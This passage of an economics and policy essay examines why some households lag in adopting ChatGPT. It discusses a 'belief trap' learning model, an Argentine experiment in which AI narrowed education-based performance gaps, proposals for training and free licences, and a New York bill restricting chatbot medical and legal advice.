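- **Price** can't explain why a household never visited the site even once, since ChatGPT has a free version. It could explain who uses the better paid models.
- **Lack of need** is still possible. Exposure is a share of browsing time, and a household that is rarely online has few hours to save even if its exposure is high.
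- **Lack of skill** raises c, and the large gap between Stack Overflow visitors and everyone else fits this.
- **Distrust** lowers the δ that people expect. In browsing records, a household that distrusts chatbots looks the same as one that finds them dull.

The right response depends on why a household doesn't use ChatGPT. A free subscription won't help someone who thinks the answers are unreliable, nor will a class help someone who has no use for the tool. Asking non-users for their reasons would help distinguish these cases, though people don't always know why they haven't tried something.

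### Giving up too early

The model also assumes that people know, before using ChatGPT, how much time it would save them. Ma, Xu and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024). They followed the browsing of several thousand people for six months after ChatGPT's release, and fitted a model in which each person starts with a guess about how useful the tool is and revises it after each use.

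A simplified version of the revision rule is:

New belief = old belief + *w* × (latest experience − old belief)

Here *w* is how quickly someone learns. Suppose ChatGPT saves 10 minutes per use, the effort of using it is equivalent to 4 minutes, and two people both expect it to save 3. Neither would normally bother, but a news story makes them curious enough to try it once. The fast learner, with *w* = 0.3, then expects to save 5.1 minutes, which is more than the effort, and keeps using it. The slow learner, with *w* = 0.1, expects to save only 3.7 and stops, although the first try went well. One more use would have raised that expectation to 4.3 and made ChatGPT seem worthwhile.

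Ma and colleagues call this a belief trap. People who underestimate the tool don't use it, so they never get the experience that would correct that belief. Someone who happens to get a bad first answer can fall into the same trap.

In the 2026 study, people without any college education, non-white people and people with weaker English got more out of each use of ChatGPT than others did, but learned about its value more slowly. Men, younger people and those in occupations more exposed to AI gained more and learned faster.

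Among the lagging groups, this evidence suggests that less-educated people would gain more than average if they kept using ChatGPT, while older people would gain less. The household study's separate estimates for these groups are consistent with this, but they are too imprecise to be strong evidence. The 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also provides contrary evidence on age, because older users valued generative AI slightly more than younger users with similar habits did.

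Ma and colleagues' data are old and cover only the earliest version of ChatGPT. The researchers also had no measure of whether the tool helped people, and inferred their gains from their use of it over time. This makes it hard to tell someone who keeps coming back for entertainment from someone who gets their paperwork done faster.

### Whether AI is an equaliser

Experiments can measure gains directly. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant had to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, using several sources of information to diagnose the problem and propose a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

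Cruces and colleagues compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course with people who had less education. They measured scores in standard deviations, based on how widely scores varied among less-educated participants without AI:

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the more educated without AI | | | 0.548 |
| Gain from AI | 1.242 | 0.834 | |
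| Lead of the more educated with AI | | | 0.139 |

AI helped both more-educated and less-educated participants a great deal and closed three quarters of the gap between their scores. Without AI, the gap was 0.548 standard deviations, which means the average more-educated participant would have outscored about 71% of the less-educated ones, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Part of the remaining gap may come from the more educated tending to write more structured requests.

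Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less-educated people who had used the assistant scored slightly higher than those who hadn't, by 0.171 standard deviations, so using it had not stopped them from understanding the problem. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than more-educated people who had used it.

This experiment provides the best evidence that households with less education could gain at least as much as others, but its conditions differed from those at home. The task was office work, no participant was over 45, and everyone in the AI group was given the assistant and a task that suited it. At home, people have to think of using ChatGPT themselves.

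Other experiments have mostly found the same pattern among people who do the same job. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of management consultants using GPT-4, in which the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. But when Roldán (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, randomly gave students in a university debating competition AI support to prepare for one-on-one debates, the most able students benefited significantly more. In a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, which Cruces and colleagues also cite, an AI business assistant had no clear effect on average profits, but businesses that were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost.

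A plausible explanation is that AI narrows the gap between people who know more and people who know less when its output is nearly ready to use, as with a reply to an email. When people have to judge the advice and act on it, as in a live debate or a small business, those who already know more benefit more. Household tasks include both kinds. Almost anyone can use a complaint letter that ChatGPT drafts, but deciding whether a symptom is worth a trip to the emergency room takes judgement. If this explanation is right, the gains for less-educated households will depend on which tasks they use ChatGPT for.

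In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger warns against calling AI "the great equalizer" based on such experiments, which mostly involve workers whom AI helps and provide less evidence about workers it replaces. This limitation matters less for chores, because a person whose chore disappears loses no wage. It still matters for household inequality as a whole, because a family that saves an hour on paperwork may also lose a job to AI.

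Unequal adoption can cancel the equalising effect altogether. If a share of each group uses AI and gains as much as in the Argentine experiment, the gap between the two groups' averages is:

0.548 + 0.834 × (share of more-educated people using AI) − 1.242 × (share of less-educated people using AI)

There are no matching adoption rates by education in the household study, but its rates by income can stand in for them:

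| Share using AI, more and less educated | Gap between averages |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.55 |
| 20% and 13%, as in the household study in late 2024 | 0.55 |
| 66% and 41%, as in Pew's survey in February 2026 | 0.59 |
| Everybody | 0.14 |

At the household study's adoption rates, AI leaves the gap unchanged, and at Pew's rates it widens the gap slightly. The gap shrinks only if the less-educated group adopts AI at more than two thirds of the other group's rate. This is a rough illustration, since income differs from education and office tasks differ from household chores. But it suggests that who adopts AI can matter as much as who gains most from using it.

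### Training, licences and guidance

Schubert proposes free training, or free licences for the best chatbots, for older and poorer households. In the March paper, he and his co-authors also recommend training, technology literacy programmes or subsidies for groups with low adoption, such as older households.

Among the households that lag, the case for expecting gains is weakest for older ones. The study found no detectable fall in the productive share of their browsing, and Ma and colleagues found that older people got less from each use. The case is stronger for people with little education, since both the Argentine experiment and the browsing study by Ma and colleagues suggest they would gain more than average.

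Free licences would mostly help people who already use a chatbot and can't afford a better one. They could matter more as the difference between free and paid models grows, but they don't address why some households have never tried the free version.

The case for training is stronger. It makes the tool easier to learn and helps people through the first few uses, when they can fall into the belief trap. When Ma and colleagues simulated training programmes in their model, fewer people gave up too early and the differences between groups shrank. They also calculated how much extra news coverage or product improvement would have a similar effect, and concluded that narrowing the divides could be difficult.

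The draft of the household study suggests a more targeted approach, guiding people to ChatGPT from the online activities that lead naturally to it. For example, a job site could offer help with a cover letter when someone applies. The draft also suggests raising adoption among people who already do a lot of browsing that ChatGPT could replace. Both ideas are cheap and sensible, but the decomposition gives little reason to expect much from them. If older and poorer households had matched the others in both exposure and their response to it, the gaps in ever using ChatGPT would have shrunk by 13% at most.

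These proposals are untested. Ma and colleagues only simulated their training programme, and Blank and colleagues cite no trial of a real one. Lazer and colleagues' survey of workers found that people with formal AI training from their employer were more likely to save time, but employers may train the people who have the most use for AI.

A public library could run a proper trial without much difficulty. If a short course had more applicants than places, the library could allocate the places by lottery. Six months later, it could check how many people in each group used a chatbot, how long they took to complete a benefits form, and whether they completed it correctly. Accuracy matters because a course that only made people trust chatbots more could leave them worse off. The trial would also measure the average gain for people whom training persuades to start. A government would need that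 figure, since it may differ a lot from the gain for people who started on their own.

### The New York bill

Schubert also objects to New York State Senate Bill S7263. He says it would bar chatbots from giving some of the information that licensed professionals provide, such as medical or legal advice. He sees the bill as an attempt to protect workers whose jobs AI might displace, at the expense of households that benefit from the advice.

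His argument is strongest for people who can't afford a professional. A tenant with an eviction notice and no money for a lawyer would lose the chatbot's explanation and get nothing in its place. Older users could lose a lot too, since nearly half of the chatbot users over 65 in Pew's survey ask for medical advice.

Restricting such advice to licensed professionals protects clients as well as jobs. A doctor has to pass exams, and a patient can sue for negligence or complain to a board that can take away the doctor's licence. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may have no comparable remedy. People with little medical or legal knowledge stand to gain the most from good advice, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

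The household study can't settle this argument, because it has no separate efficiency figure for medical or legal questions and no way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To weigh the bill's benefits against its drawbacks, legislators would need to know how often chatbots get such questions wrong and what people would do if they couldn't ask a chatbot.
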